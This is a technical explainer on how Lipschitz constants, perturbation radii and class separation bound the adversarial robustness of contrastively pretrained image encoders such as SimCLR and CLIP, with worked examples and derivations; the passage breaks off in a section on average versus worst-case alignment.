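# Adversarial robustness of contrastively pretrained representations: Lipschitz bounds and what they imply for transfer

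## Contrastive encoders, adversarial perturbations and Lipschitz continuity

An encoder f is a neural network that turns an input x, such as a photograph, into a vector f(x). This vector is the input's representation, and its entries are features. Training a large encoder is expensive, so engineers tend to do it once, on unlabelled data, and then feed the features to whatever classifier a later task needs. Contrastive pretraining is a standard way to train the encoder. It places paired inputs close together in feature space and other inputs apart.

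An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Lipschitz continuity is a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If an encoder has a tight limit, a tiny change to the image cannot cause a huge change in the features, whichever classifier uses them. Without a tight limit, the encoder may pass the same weakness to every classifier that uses it.

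### How contrastive pretraining works

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, the best-known contrastive method for images. SimCLR takes a batch of N images and makes two altered copies, or views, of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and the other 2(N − 1) views in the batch serve as negatives for that pair. A batch of 8,192 images therefore gives 16,382 negatives per pair.

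The choice of alterations affects what the network learns. Crops of one photograph mostly share their colours, so a network trained with cropping alone can match views by colour histogram and learn little else. Adding colour distortion prevents this. But these alterations are all large and random, and the basic training method includes none of the tiny, deliberately chosen alterations that an attacker uses.

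Training minimises a loss called InfoNCE. The name goes back to van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who trained encoders to pick out the true continuation of a sound recording among random alternatives. In the form that Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026), in *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, give for current practice, it reads:

InfoNCE(f) = −E [ log ( exp(s(u, v₀)/τ) / Σᵢ exp(s(u, vᵢ)/τ) ) ], where i runs from 0 to K.

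Here u is the feature vector of one view, the anchor, v₀ is the feature vector of its positive, and v₁ to v_K are those of K negatives. The function s is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it lies between −1 and 1. E is the average over the data. The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability of picking the positive out of K + 1 candidates, so InfoNCE is an ordinary classification loss for identifying the positive.

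The loss depends strongly on the temperature τ. Suppose the anchor has similarity 0.9 with its positive and 0.1 with each of 100 negatives. At τ = 0.1, the probability of the right match is about 97% and the loss is close to zero. At τ = 1, the same features give a probability of only 2% and a loss of 3.8. For unit vectors, similarity also determines distance, since ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2s(u, v), so raising the similarity of a positive pair pulls its two vectors together.

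SimCLR applies this loss to the output of a projection head g, a small extra network that maps the features f(x) (2,048 of them in the standard version) to 128 numbers. Chen and colleagues discard g after training. Any guarantee from a low loss therefore applies to g(f(x)), while a later classifier receives f(x).

A positive pair can also consist of an image and its caption. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image–caption pairs, using one encoder for images and another for text. In a batch of N pairs, the N true pairings are the positives and the N² − N wrong ones are the negatives. Half of the symmetric loss measures how well the model picks the caption for each image, and the other half measures how well it picks the image for each caption.

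Contrastive training uses no class labels, yet images of the same class tend to end up near one another. Part of the explanation is that few negatives share the anchor's class when there are many classes. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, proved that a loss closely related to InfoNCE exceeds a version without same-class negatives by at most log(1 + e²/(C − 1)), for C classes of equal size. This bound is about 0.6 for ten classes and 0.007 for a thousand. But it holds for any division of the data into C equal groups, even a random one, so it cannot explain why images group by class rather than in some other way. That has to come from the views, the network or the data.

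### Linear probes, fine-tuning and zero-shot classification

The simplest way to reuse an encoder is with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the features that the frozen encoder produces from the new task's labelled images. Chen and colleagues got 76.5% accuracy with a linear probe on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A probe can use only the information that a linear function can extract from the features. When van den Oord and colleagues used their speech features to recognise phones, the basic sounds of speech, a linear classifier scored 64.6% and a classifier with one hidden layer scored 72.5%.

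Fine-tuning also trains the encoder's weights on the new task. It helps most when labels are scarce. SimCLR fine-tuned with 1% of the ImageNet labels reached 85.8% top-5 accuracy. But fine-tuning replaces f with a different function, so a robustness bound proved for the original f may not hold for the new one.

Zero-shot classification needs no labelled images. With CLIP, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each text into a vector. CLIP then assigns an image to the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's features. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million training examples. They point out that this procedure is a linear classifier on normalised image features, with the text encoder supplying the weights. An attacker who can change the image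 features therefore threatens a zero-shot classifier in much the same way as they threaten a linear probe.

### Perturbation balls and robust accuracy

Let the perturbation radius ε be the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured in a chosen norm ‖·‖. The perturbation ball around x contains every input x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε. An adversarial example is an input in this ball that the classifier gets wrong even though it gets x right. Image research mostly uses the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value.

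The same ε allows perturbations of very different sizes in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image has 3,072 values, here scaled from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. If the attacker shifts every value by the full amount, the change has an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. That is about 55 times the largest change allowed by an ℓ2 radius of 8/255.

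Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under attack. Nobody can check every point of a ball in 3,072 dimensions, so researchers search it for an input that the classifier gets wrong. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack. PGD takes a step that raises the classifier's loss, moves the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks, including two self-tuning versions of PGD, and counts an input as robust only if all four fail.

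A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a different search might have found an adversarial example. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but two of them. For 13 models, the drop was more than 10%. In one model, the gradients that PGD follows had vanished almost everywhere, so the attack had no direction to move in. Rescaling the model's outputs gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of its robust accuracy. AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object that it provides no way to check how close it comes to the worst case. Their own sets of attacks match or beat it on most of the 13 defences they held out for testing.

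A successful attack, by contrast, proves that the model is not robust at that input, and attacks on ordinary contrastive encoders almost always succeed. In *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning*, Ghofrani and Jamshidi (2025) trained a SimCLR encoder and a linear probe on CIFAR-10. The probe classified 86.65% of unaltered test images correctly. Under 20-step PGD, its accuracy fell to 0.13% at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 and to zero at 8/255. The attacker had access to all the weights and attacked the encoder and probe as a single network, so these figures alone cannot show how much of the failure is due to the encoder.

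### Global and local Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant gives a limit that holds for every point of the perturbation ball at once, including the points no attack ever tries. The encoder f has Lipschitz constant L if

‖f(x) − f(x')‖ ≤ L‖x − x'‖ for all inputs x and x'.

A perturbation of size ε therefore moves the features by at most Lε. Any larger value of L also satisfies the inequality but gives a weaker bound, so the smallest valid L is the most useful. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) defines this smallest L as the supremum of the ratio ‖f(x) − f(x')‖ / ‖x − x'‖ and allows the numerator and denominator to use different norms. Interpreting a value of L therefore requires knowing which norm measures the input and which measures the features.

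This L is global, meaning it has to hold for every pair of inputs, including those that are far apart or don't resemble photographs. A local constant has to hold only near one input. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) works out the difference for the ReLU, a function that many networks apply to each number passing through them. The ReLU returns max(0, y), so its slope is 0 for negative y and 1 for positive y, and its global Lipschitz constant is 1.

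Now suppose an attacker can shift y by at most 2. From y = −3, the attacker can only reach −1, so the output stays at 0 and the local constant is 0. From y = −1, the attacker can reach 1, which raises the output by 1 for a shift of 2, so the local constant is 1/2. From y = 3, the output changes by as much as the input, so the local constant is 1. The global constant bounds the output change by 2 in all three cases, but the largest possible changes are 0, 1 and 2.

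Authors define "local" differently. Avant and Morgansen compare each point of the ball only with its centre, while Splittgerber compares any two points of the region. On the interval from −3 to 1, the ReLU has a constant of 1/2 under the first definition and 1 under the second, because the second also compares pairs of positive numbers. Both definitions limit how far an attack can move an input's representation, but the first gives the tighter limit.

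The gap between the global and local Lipschitz constants matters far more for deep networks than in this toy case, and neither constant is easy to compute. Finding the exact constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, which in practice rules it out for large encoders, so people use upper bounds, which can be very loose. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), an early paper on adversarial examples, already warned that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large bound does not show that any exist.

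### Class centres and spread

Whether a Lipschitz bound L is small enough depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by ten also multiplies L by ten, but a classifier that picks the nearest class centre makes the same decisions as before. Lε, an upper bound on how far a perturbation of size ε can move the features, therefore has to be compared with the distances between classes.

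The class centre μ is the mean of f(x) over the inputs of one class. Intra-class spread is how far the features of that class lie from each other or from μ. Two common measures are the diameter, which is the largest distance between any two feature vectors of the class, and the root mean square distance σ, which is the square root of the average of ‖f(x) − μ‖². These can differ a lot. For example, if nine features lie at 0 on a line and a tenth lies at 10, then μ is 1, the diameter is 10 and σ is 3. The diameter is the safer measure for a guarantee about every input, because σ averages over the class and can be small even when one image's features lie far from the rest.

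Luthra and colleagues divide σ² by the squared distance between two class centres. Rescaling all the features does not change this ratio, and a small value means that the classes form compact, well-separated groups. They compute the ratio on unattacked images. An attacker can widen a class by shifting its feature vectors, but L and ε together limit how much.

A class whose features cluster tightly on clean images can therefore still be vulnerable if small changes to those images move the features a long way. Such sensitivity doesn't necessarily make every classifier vulnerable, since the features may move in directions that a given classifier ignores. In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) call the underlying problem "cross-task robustness transferability": robustness can be lost between pretraining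 and the downstream classifier because they solve different tasks. Ghofrani and Jamshidi's result concerns one encoder with one kind of classifier, trained on the same images. But one encoder can be used for many tasks, as when Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on more than 30 datasets, and it remains an open question whether the encoder's sensitivity to small input changes then affects every classifier that uses it.

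## How a Lipschitz constant and a perturbation radius bound the spread of a class

*RUSH* (Pang, Liu and Zhou, 2022) states that an attack can move one input's features by at most Lε in a SimCLR-style encoder. This bound also limits how far a whole class can spread. Extending it from one input to a class requires only the triangle inequality (the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third). Distances between inputs and between features are ℓ2 unless otherwise stated.

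### Three bounds on spread

Let D be the input diameter of a class, meaning the largest distance between any two of its clean inputs. Take two inputs x and y from the class, and let the attacker replace them with x' and y', each at most ε from the original. Then

‖x' − y'‖ ≤ ‖x' − x‖ + ‖x − y‖ + ‖y − y'‖ ≤ ε + D + ε,

and the Lipschitz condition turns this into a bound on the features:

‖f(x') − f(y')‖ ≤ L‖x' − y'‖ ≤ L(D + 2ε).

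If an encoder has Lipschitz constant L, a class has diameter D in input space, and an attacker can move each input by at most ε, then the attacked class has diameter at most L(D + 2ε) in feature space. This bound is tight without further assumptions, because the encoder f(x) = Lx reaches it when the attacker moves the two most distant inputs directly away from each other.

For real images, D tends to be much larger than ε. If two images of a class can be up to 20 apart and ε is 1.74, the bound is 23.48L, of which the attack accounts for only 3.48L. If the encoder scales its features to length 1, no two of them can be more than 2 apart, so the bound is informative only for L below about 0.085. It is better to measure the diameter of the clean features and add 2Lε, because that diameter can't exceed LD and may be much smaller.

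The bound also has an average version for clean inputs. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Perfectly Balanced* that the mean distance of a group's features from their centre is at most L times the mean distance between two random inputs from the group. They need this result for subclasses, such as the individual animals within a broad class "animal".

The second bound starts from the root mean square distance σ of the clean features from the class centre μ. An attack on x gives

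‖f(x') − μ‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − μ‖ + Lε.

Squaring the right-hand side and averaging over the class gives σ² + 2Lε·E‖f(x) − μ‖ + L²ε². The mean distance E‖f(x) − μ‖ is at most the root mean square distance σ, so this average is at most σ² + 2Lεσ + L²ε² = (σ + Lε)². The root mean square distance after the attack is therefore at most σ + Lε, even if the attacker picks the worst perturbation for each input separately. With σ = 0.1, L = 0.1 and ε = 1.74, this bound is 0.274.

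Here μ is still the mean of the clean features. The attack may also shift the mean, but the bound still holds, because the root mean square distance from a set of points to its own mean is never larger than to any other point.

The third bound needs neither D nor σ. If the perturbation balls of x and y overlap, some input w lies within ε of both, and

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(w)‖ + ‖f(w) − f(y)‖ ≤ 2Lε.

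If each ball in a chain of inputs x₀, x₁, …, x_m overlaps the next, adding up the m steps gives ‖f(x₀) − f(x_m)‖ ≤ 2mLε. If the attacker also perturbs the two end points, each perturbation adds another Lε to the bound.

With a global constant, the chain is unnecessary, because its ends are at most 2mε apart and applying the Lipschitz condition to them directly gives a bound of at most 2mLε. The chain is useful when L is only local. Avant and Morgansen's local constant covers only comparisons between a point in a ball and the centre of that ball, and every step of the chain is such a comparison. The encoder then has to be smooth only around the images in the chain. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) relies on a related idea, that small neighbourhoods connect the inputs of a class well enough for consistency between neighbours to spread through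 the class.

### From spread to a guaranteed prediction

Whether a given spread does any harm depends on where the other classes are. Consider the classifier that assigns a feature vector z to the class with the nearest centre, with all centres computed in advance from clean images. It prefers class A to class B as long as ‖z − μ_B‖² − ‖z − μ_A‖² is positive. Multiplying out the squares cancels the ‖z‖² terms and leaves

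2⟨z, μ_A − μ_B⟩ + ‖μ_B‖² − ‖μ_A‖²,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. If the attacker moves z by a vector v, this expression changes by 2⟨v, μ_A − μ_B⟩, so it falls by at most 2‖v‖‖μ_A − μ_B‖. Since ‖v‖ is at most Lε, class A keeps its lead over class B whenever

Lε < (‖z − μ_B‖² − ‖z − μ_A‖²) / (2‖μ_A − μ_B‖).

The right-hand side is the distance from z to the boundary, the flat surface halfway between the two centres. With more than two classes, the condition has to hold for every other class B.

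Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, use the same expression for classifiers that compare an input with stored prototypes. They also give a cruder version, (‖z − μ_B‖ − ‖z − μ_A‖)/2, which is half the difference between the two distances and needs only the triangle inequality. The two agree if z lies on the line segment between the centres, but off that line the cruder version underestimates the distance to the boundary. For example, suppose the centres are 1.0 apart and z sits 0.3 along the line from μ_A and 0.4 to the side of it. The true distance to the boundary is 0.2, but the cruder version gives 0.15.

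The spread bounds extend this guarantee from one input to a class. Let d be the distance from μ_A to the nearest other centre, so that the boundary is at least d/2 from μ_A. If every clean feature of class A lies within R of μ_A, the entire class is protected when R + Lε < d/2. If only σ is known, Markov's inequality (a bound on how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average) shows that an attack can push at most a share (σ + Lε)²/(d/2)² of the inputs to a distance of d/2 or more from μ_A. For d = 1 and the numbers above, that share is 0.274²/0.25, or about 30%, so at least about 70% of the class is safe. At ε = 0, the formula reduces to four times the ratio of spread to separation that Luthra and colleagues compute on clean images.

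### A worked example, and the price of changing norms

Suppose two class centres are 1.0 apart and z lies on the line between them, 0.3 from its own centre and 0.7 from the other. The margin is (0.49 − 0.09)/2 = 0.2. The attacker can perturb a 32 by 32 colour image within the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

L bounds changes measured in the ℓ2 norm, so the calculation multiplies the ℓ∞ radius by √n to get an ℓ2 radius. For an image with n = 3,072 pixel values, that radius is 1.74.

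- With L = 0.1, the features move by at most 0.174. This is less than 0.2, so no attack within the radius can change the answer.
- With L = 0.5, the bound is 0.87 and guarantees nothing at this radius.

The cut-off is at L ≈ 0.115. An encoder with L = 0.5 still guarantees the answer for ℓ2 changes below 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Dividing by √n converts this to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0072, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

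Larger images require a smaller L. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so 8/255 in ℓ∞ allows an ℓ2 change of 12.2, and the same margin of 0.2 then requires L below about 0.016. Part of this reduction is an artefact of converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2, which assumes that the encoder is most sensitive to a perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255. A Lipschitz constant that measures input changes directly in ℓ∞ avoids this assumption. For n input values, it is at most √n times the ℓ2 constant and can be much smaller.

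### Where the margin argument comes from

Dividing a margin by a rate of change predates contrastive encoders. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) used this method in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* to give the first robustness guarantees for individual inputs. Their classifier scores each class and picks the highest. To change the answer from c to j, an attacker has to close the gap between the two scores, which can shrink no faster than its steepest slope. They call the steepest slope within a ball of radius R the local cross-Lipschitz constant. Dividing the gap by this constant gives a safe distance, provided that the result doesn't exceed R. For linear scores, the slope is the same everywhere and the bound is exact, which is why the nearest-centre margin above is an exact distance in feature space.

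Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, adapted the argument to large networks by using a global constant. If M is the correct class's score minus the next-highest score, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, no perturbation smaller than M/(√2·L) can change the predicted class. The √2 appears because a perturbation of size ε can lower the correct score and raise another at the same time. The squares of these two changes sum to at most (Lε)², so together they can reduce the margin by at most √2·Lε.

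A second version, better suited to pretrained encoders, multiplies the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors in that layer. If the weight vectors are the class centres and the offsets are chosen suitably, this is the nearest-centre condition again. The same reasoning applies to any linear probe.

### What a small or large constant leaves open

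A small L is useful only if the class centres stay apart. An encoder that maps every image to the same point has L = 0 and no spread, but its class centres coincide, so no classifier can tell the classes apart. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that their training method would produce a constant function like this if a user demanded an extremely large safe radius.

Reducing the spread of each class helps with tasks that use those classes but can hurt tasks that have to divide them, even when the class centres are well separated. Chen, Fu and colleagues study supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to pull each class together and can collapse it to a single point. They trained encoders on CIFAR-10 with only two labels, animal and vehicle, and then fitted a linear probe to recognise all ten original classes. The probe reached 51.8% accuracy on the supervised contrastive features, compared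 with 77.6% on features trained with InfoNCE.

A large L doesn't show that an attack exists. Suppose an encoder has one input and one feature, which is 0 for inputs up to 0.495, rises linearly to 1 at 0.505 and stays there. Its global Lipschitz constant is 100. If one class has inputs below 0.2 and the other has inputs above 0.8, a perturbation of 0.29 doesn't change the feature for any input in either class, though Lε is 29. Hein and Andriushchenko similarly note that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions, with sharp jumps between them, and that the jumps alone determine the global constant.

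Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much the guarantee can understate robustness. For a small, normally trained network, the median perturbation that their method could rule out had ℓ2 length 0.012, while the median successful attack was about 80 times as long, at 0.97. Most of the gap came from their upper bound on the global constant, which they estimated was about 40 times too high. They also estimated that replacing the global constant with local ones would gain another factor of 1.13, leaving a factor of 1.82 between the local bound and the attacks. After training that rewarded a large margin relative to L, the overall factor fell to 1.72 and the median guaranteed radius rose to 1.02, so the looseness of the guarantee depends heavily on how the network was trained.

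Separation between classes can still help when a small perturbation moves the features so far that L gives no protection. In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) let the attacker move a feature vector any distance, but only along a random direction. They proved that if a classifier must always answer, the attack succeeds almost half the time on at least one class, however well separated the classes are. A classifier that may say "don't know" can do much better. It answers only if a training example lies close by, and a random direction rarely leads near the wrong class when classes are far apart in a high-dimensional feature space.

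### Separation in input space

All this assumes that a smooth function can separate the classes. If a dog photograph and a cat photograph differed by less than ε, no classifier could be both accurate and robust on the pair. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) shows that such a function exists whenever the classes are far enough apart.

A dataset is r-separated if inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart. For such data, give each class a score equal to the distance from x to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and let the classifier pick the class with the lowest score. Moving x by some amount changes its distance to any set by at most that amount, so each score has Lipschitz constant 1/r. An input of class A starts with a score of 0 for A and at least 2 for every other class. After a perturbation smaller than r,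 its score for A is still below 1 and all the others are still above 1. The classifier is therefore perfectly accurate and robust up to radius r. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, also show that classifiers with strong Lipschitz guarantees exist, and attribute the weak guarantees in practice to the usual methods of computing the Lipschitz constant.

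Yang and colleagues then measured the separation of four image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and a nine-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives ℓ∞ distances between training images. For the last column, they replaced the true labels with random ones.

| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between classes | Smallest distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
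| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

The between-class distance exceeds 2ε in every row, so balls of radius ε around training images of different classes don't overlap. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, this holds only after removing a few images, mostly duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy pictures. Distances from test images to training images of other classes are slightly larger.

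These measurements come from samples, and the underlying distributions may contain closer pairs. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) takes the opposite view by considering every possible array of pixels. Among these arrays, almost every image in a class has a neighbour outside the class, and the distance between them shrinks towards zero, relative to typical distances, as images get larger. The two results are compatible because nearly all pixel arrays look like noise, and Yang and colleagues claim robustness only around real photographs.

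Training also may not find a robust classifier even when one exists. When Yang and colleagues trained standard networks on the test images too, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 reached 99.99%, so the architecture can represent such a classifier. Without the test images in training, their best accuracy under the same kind of attack was 52.32%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a lack of data can be the obstacle. For any dataset size, there are families of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, yet every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy.

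### Why chains of perturbation balls rarely form

The same distances undermine the third spread bound. Two balls overlap only if their centres are at most 2ε apart, which is 0.062 for CIFAR-10. Random labels put about nine in ten pairs into different classes, so the last column of the table is close to the smallest distance between any two images. For CIFAR-10 it is 0.125, twice the limit for overlap, and the nearest training image with a different random label is on average 0.476 away. A chain of overlapping balls will therefore almost never connect one CIFAR-10 image to another. SVHN and Restricted ImageNet contain a few near or exact duplicates, but their average distances, 0.259 and 0.485, are also far above 2ε.

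A larger radius would not help much either. With the true labels, a CIFAR-10 training image is on average 0.479 from the nearest image of another class, almost the same as the 0.476 for random labels. Balls large enough to link most images to their own class would also link many of them to other classes.

The chain argument therefore needs neighbourhoods that reach further within a class than between classes. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) replaces each ball with the set of an image's augmented views, because crops of two different cars can show nearly the same tyre.

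## How augmented views tie a class together

The contrastive loss pulls each photograph towards its own augmented views, such as crops. It never directly pulls two photographs of cars together, and it pushes them apart when they are in the same batch. But if a crop of one car closely resembles a crop of another, a smooth encoder has to place the two crops close together. Each photograph lies near its own crop, so the photographs end up close as well.

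In *Towards the Generalization of Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Huang, Yi and colleagues (2021) used this mechanism to derive an error bound for clean images. Extending their proof to attacked images requires only one more term, which depends only on the Lipschitz constant L.

### The augmented distance

Let the views of x be everything the augmentations (the random crops, colour changes and so on) can make of it, including x itself. The augmented distance between two images is the distance between their most similar views:

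d_A(x, y) = the smallest ‖v − w‖, where v is a view of x and w is a view of y.

Two photographs of dogs against different backgrounds may differ in almost every pixel, even though crops of the dogs' heads nearly match. If the heads have similar shapes but different colours, colour distortion can bring them closer. Adding a new kind of augmentation never increases the augmented distance, because it only adds views to choose from.

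Huang and colleagues call a set of augmentations a (σ, δ)-augmentation if every class has a "main part" that contains at least a share σ of the class's images and in which any two images have an augmented distance of at most δ. (Here σ is a share of images, not the root mean square distance of the previous section.) They call an input well aligned if the features of any two of its views are within distance a of each other. R is the share of inputs that are not well aligned.

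Now take two well-aligned images x and y from the main part of one class, and let v and w be their closest views. Then

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(v)‖ + ‖f(v) − f(w)‖ + ‖f(w) − f(y)‖ ≤ a + Lδ + a.

The two outer steps use alignment, and only the middle one uses the Lipschitz constant. The resulting bound can be much smaller than the elementary bound LD, which applies L to the full distance D between the images. With L = 0.1 and images up to 20 apart, LD is 2, which rules nothing out because features of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. With δ = 0.5 and a = 0.025, the new bound is 0.1.

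### From close features to an error bound

The theorem concerns the nearest-centre classifier, with each class centre averaged over all views of all images in the class. It assumes that every feature vector has length r and that images from different classes never share a view. Let p be the share of inputs in the smallest class, and define

ρ = 2(1 − σ) + R/p + σ(Lδ + 2a)/r.

If every pair of class centres satisfies

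⟨μ_A, μ_B⟩ < r²(1 − ρ − √(2ρ) − Δ/2),

then the classifier gets at most a share (1 − σ) + R of inputs wrong. Here Δ is 1 − ‖μ‖²/r² for the shortest centre, and it corrects for centres of unequal length.

The proof shows that a well-aligned image in the main part has an inner product of at least r²(1 − ρ) with its own centre. The first two terms of ρ allow for the rest of the class, whose features could be anywhere. An inner product this large puts the image's feature vector within r√(2ρ) of its centre, which limits its inner product with every other centre. The classifier therefore gets all these images right, and the error bound counts the remaining images as mistakes.

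For example, let r = 1, σ = 1, R = 0, Lδ = 0.05 and 2a = 0.05, and assume the centres have full length, so that Δ = 0. Then ρ = 0.1, and the inner product of any two centres must be below 1 − 0.1 − √0.2, or about 0.45, which means they must be at least 63° apart. Setting Δ to zero has little effect here. If all features of a class lie within 0.1 of each other, the squared length of their mean is at least 0.995, so accounting for the centres' actual length lowers the threshold by at most 0.0025.

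Huang and colleagues also tried to derive the separation of the centres from the part of InfoNCE that pushes negatives apart. But for well-aligned features of length 1, their upper bound on the inner product of two centres is always above 4, and the true value can't exceed 1, so in practice one has to measure the separation on labelled images.

Their experiments support the role of the augmented distance, though only by correlation. They trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with different sets of augmentations and classified test images by their nearest neighbours in feature space. Cropping alone gave 62.7% accuracy, and adding blurring, greyscale conversion, colour distortion and flipping raised it to 89.8%. For ten pairs of augmentations, they also estimated σ at a fixed δ by searching each class for a large group of images that all lie within δ of each other. Cropping with colour distortion had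 both the largest σ and the lowest error. But colour distortion also stops the network from matching views by colour histogram, which could explain part of the gain independently of the augmented distance.

### Adding an attacker

Huang and colleagues consider only clean test images. The following extension to attacked images does not appear in their paper.

Let an attacker replace the test image x with x', where ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε. For any view w of another well-aligned image in the main part of the same class,

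‖f(x') − f(w)‖ ≤ ‖f(x') − f(x)‖ + ‖f(x) − f(w)‖ ≤ Lε + Lδ + 2a.

The rest of the proof uses only this distance and the fact that f(x') has length r. It therefore still holds with

ρ = 2(1 − σ) + R/p + σ(Lδ + 2a + Lε)/r.

If the centres, computed from clean data, satisfy the condition with this larger ρ, any attack within radius ε can succeed on at most a fraction (1 − σ) + R of inputs.

In the example, L = 0.1 and ε = 1.74 give Lε ≈ 0.17. This raises ρ from 0.1 to 0.27 and lowers the threshold from 0.45 to 1 − 0.27 − √0.54, or about −0.005. Only about 200 vectors of equal length can have pairwise inner products that low, so no arrangement of ImageNet's 1,000 class centres would meet the condition.

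Most of that collapse comes from the proof, not the attack. If two unit vectors are 0.27 apart, their inner product is 0.96, but the proof uses only the weaker lower bound of 0.73. Converting that back into a distance gives 0.73, nearly three times the original. The triangle inequality gives a much tighter bound. An attacked feature vector lies within 0.27 of every clean feature vector of its class, and so within 0.27 of the class centre. The classifier is therefore right whenever the centres are more than 0.54 apart. For centres of length 1, that means an inner product below about 0.85.

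The direct argument still holds when some of the class lies outside the main part. The features outside it are at most 2 away from the attacked feature, so if they make up a tenth of the class, they add at most 0.2 to the attacked feature's distance from the centre. The main part is then protected if the centres are more than 0.94 apart.

Contrastive training reduces a, and the choice of augmentations determines δ, but alignment does not reduce the Lε that an attack adds to the distance. Even if a and δ were both zero, an attacker could still move the features by up to Lε, because the perturbed image is generally not one of the views that training aligned. A crop depends on about four numbers (its position, size and shape), and colour distortion adds another four (brightness, contrast, saturation and hue), whereas an attacker on CIFAR-10 can change each of the 3,072 pixel values separately.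 An encoder could map all views of a class to the same features, with features that still change sharply just outside that set.

Training on aligned views may make an encoder smoother, but the theorem takes L as given. If training also used perturbed images as positives, the alignment error would cover those perturbations directly.

### A clean guarantee that lets L grow

A small error on clean images doesn't require a small L. Duan, Jiao and colleagues (2024) use the same Lipschitz step in *Unsupervised Transfer Learning via Adversarial Contrastive Training* to analyse a method they later renamed Adv-SSL. Its loss is the mean squared distance between the features of two views, plus a penalty that keeps the encoder from mapping every image to the same point. "Adversarial" refers to a matrix G in the penalty, which is chosen to maximise the loss while the encoder is trained to minimise it.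 The method uses no adversarial perturbations. The maximising G has a simple formula, and with it the penalty measures how far the features are from being uncorrelated with one another.

Their theorem guarantees low error on a later task if there are enough unlabelled images and the augmentations become strong enough. It allows the network's Lipschitz constant L to grow with the number n of unlabelled images, roughly as √n for inputs with thousands of pixel values, but requires δ to shrink slightly faster than 1/√n. With 100 times as much data, L may be about 10 times larger, but δ must be more than 10 times smaller, so Lδ still falls. The attacker's ε doesn't shrink with n, so the bound Lε would be about 10 times larger. A trained network may have a much smaller constant than the theorem allows, but the guarantee doesn't require it.

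### Average and worst-case alignment

The alignment error a is a worst case over all views of an image. But InfoNCE rewards average alignment over randomly drawn views, so a few rare views can lie far from the others without raising the loss much.

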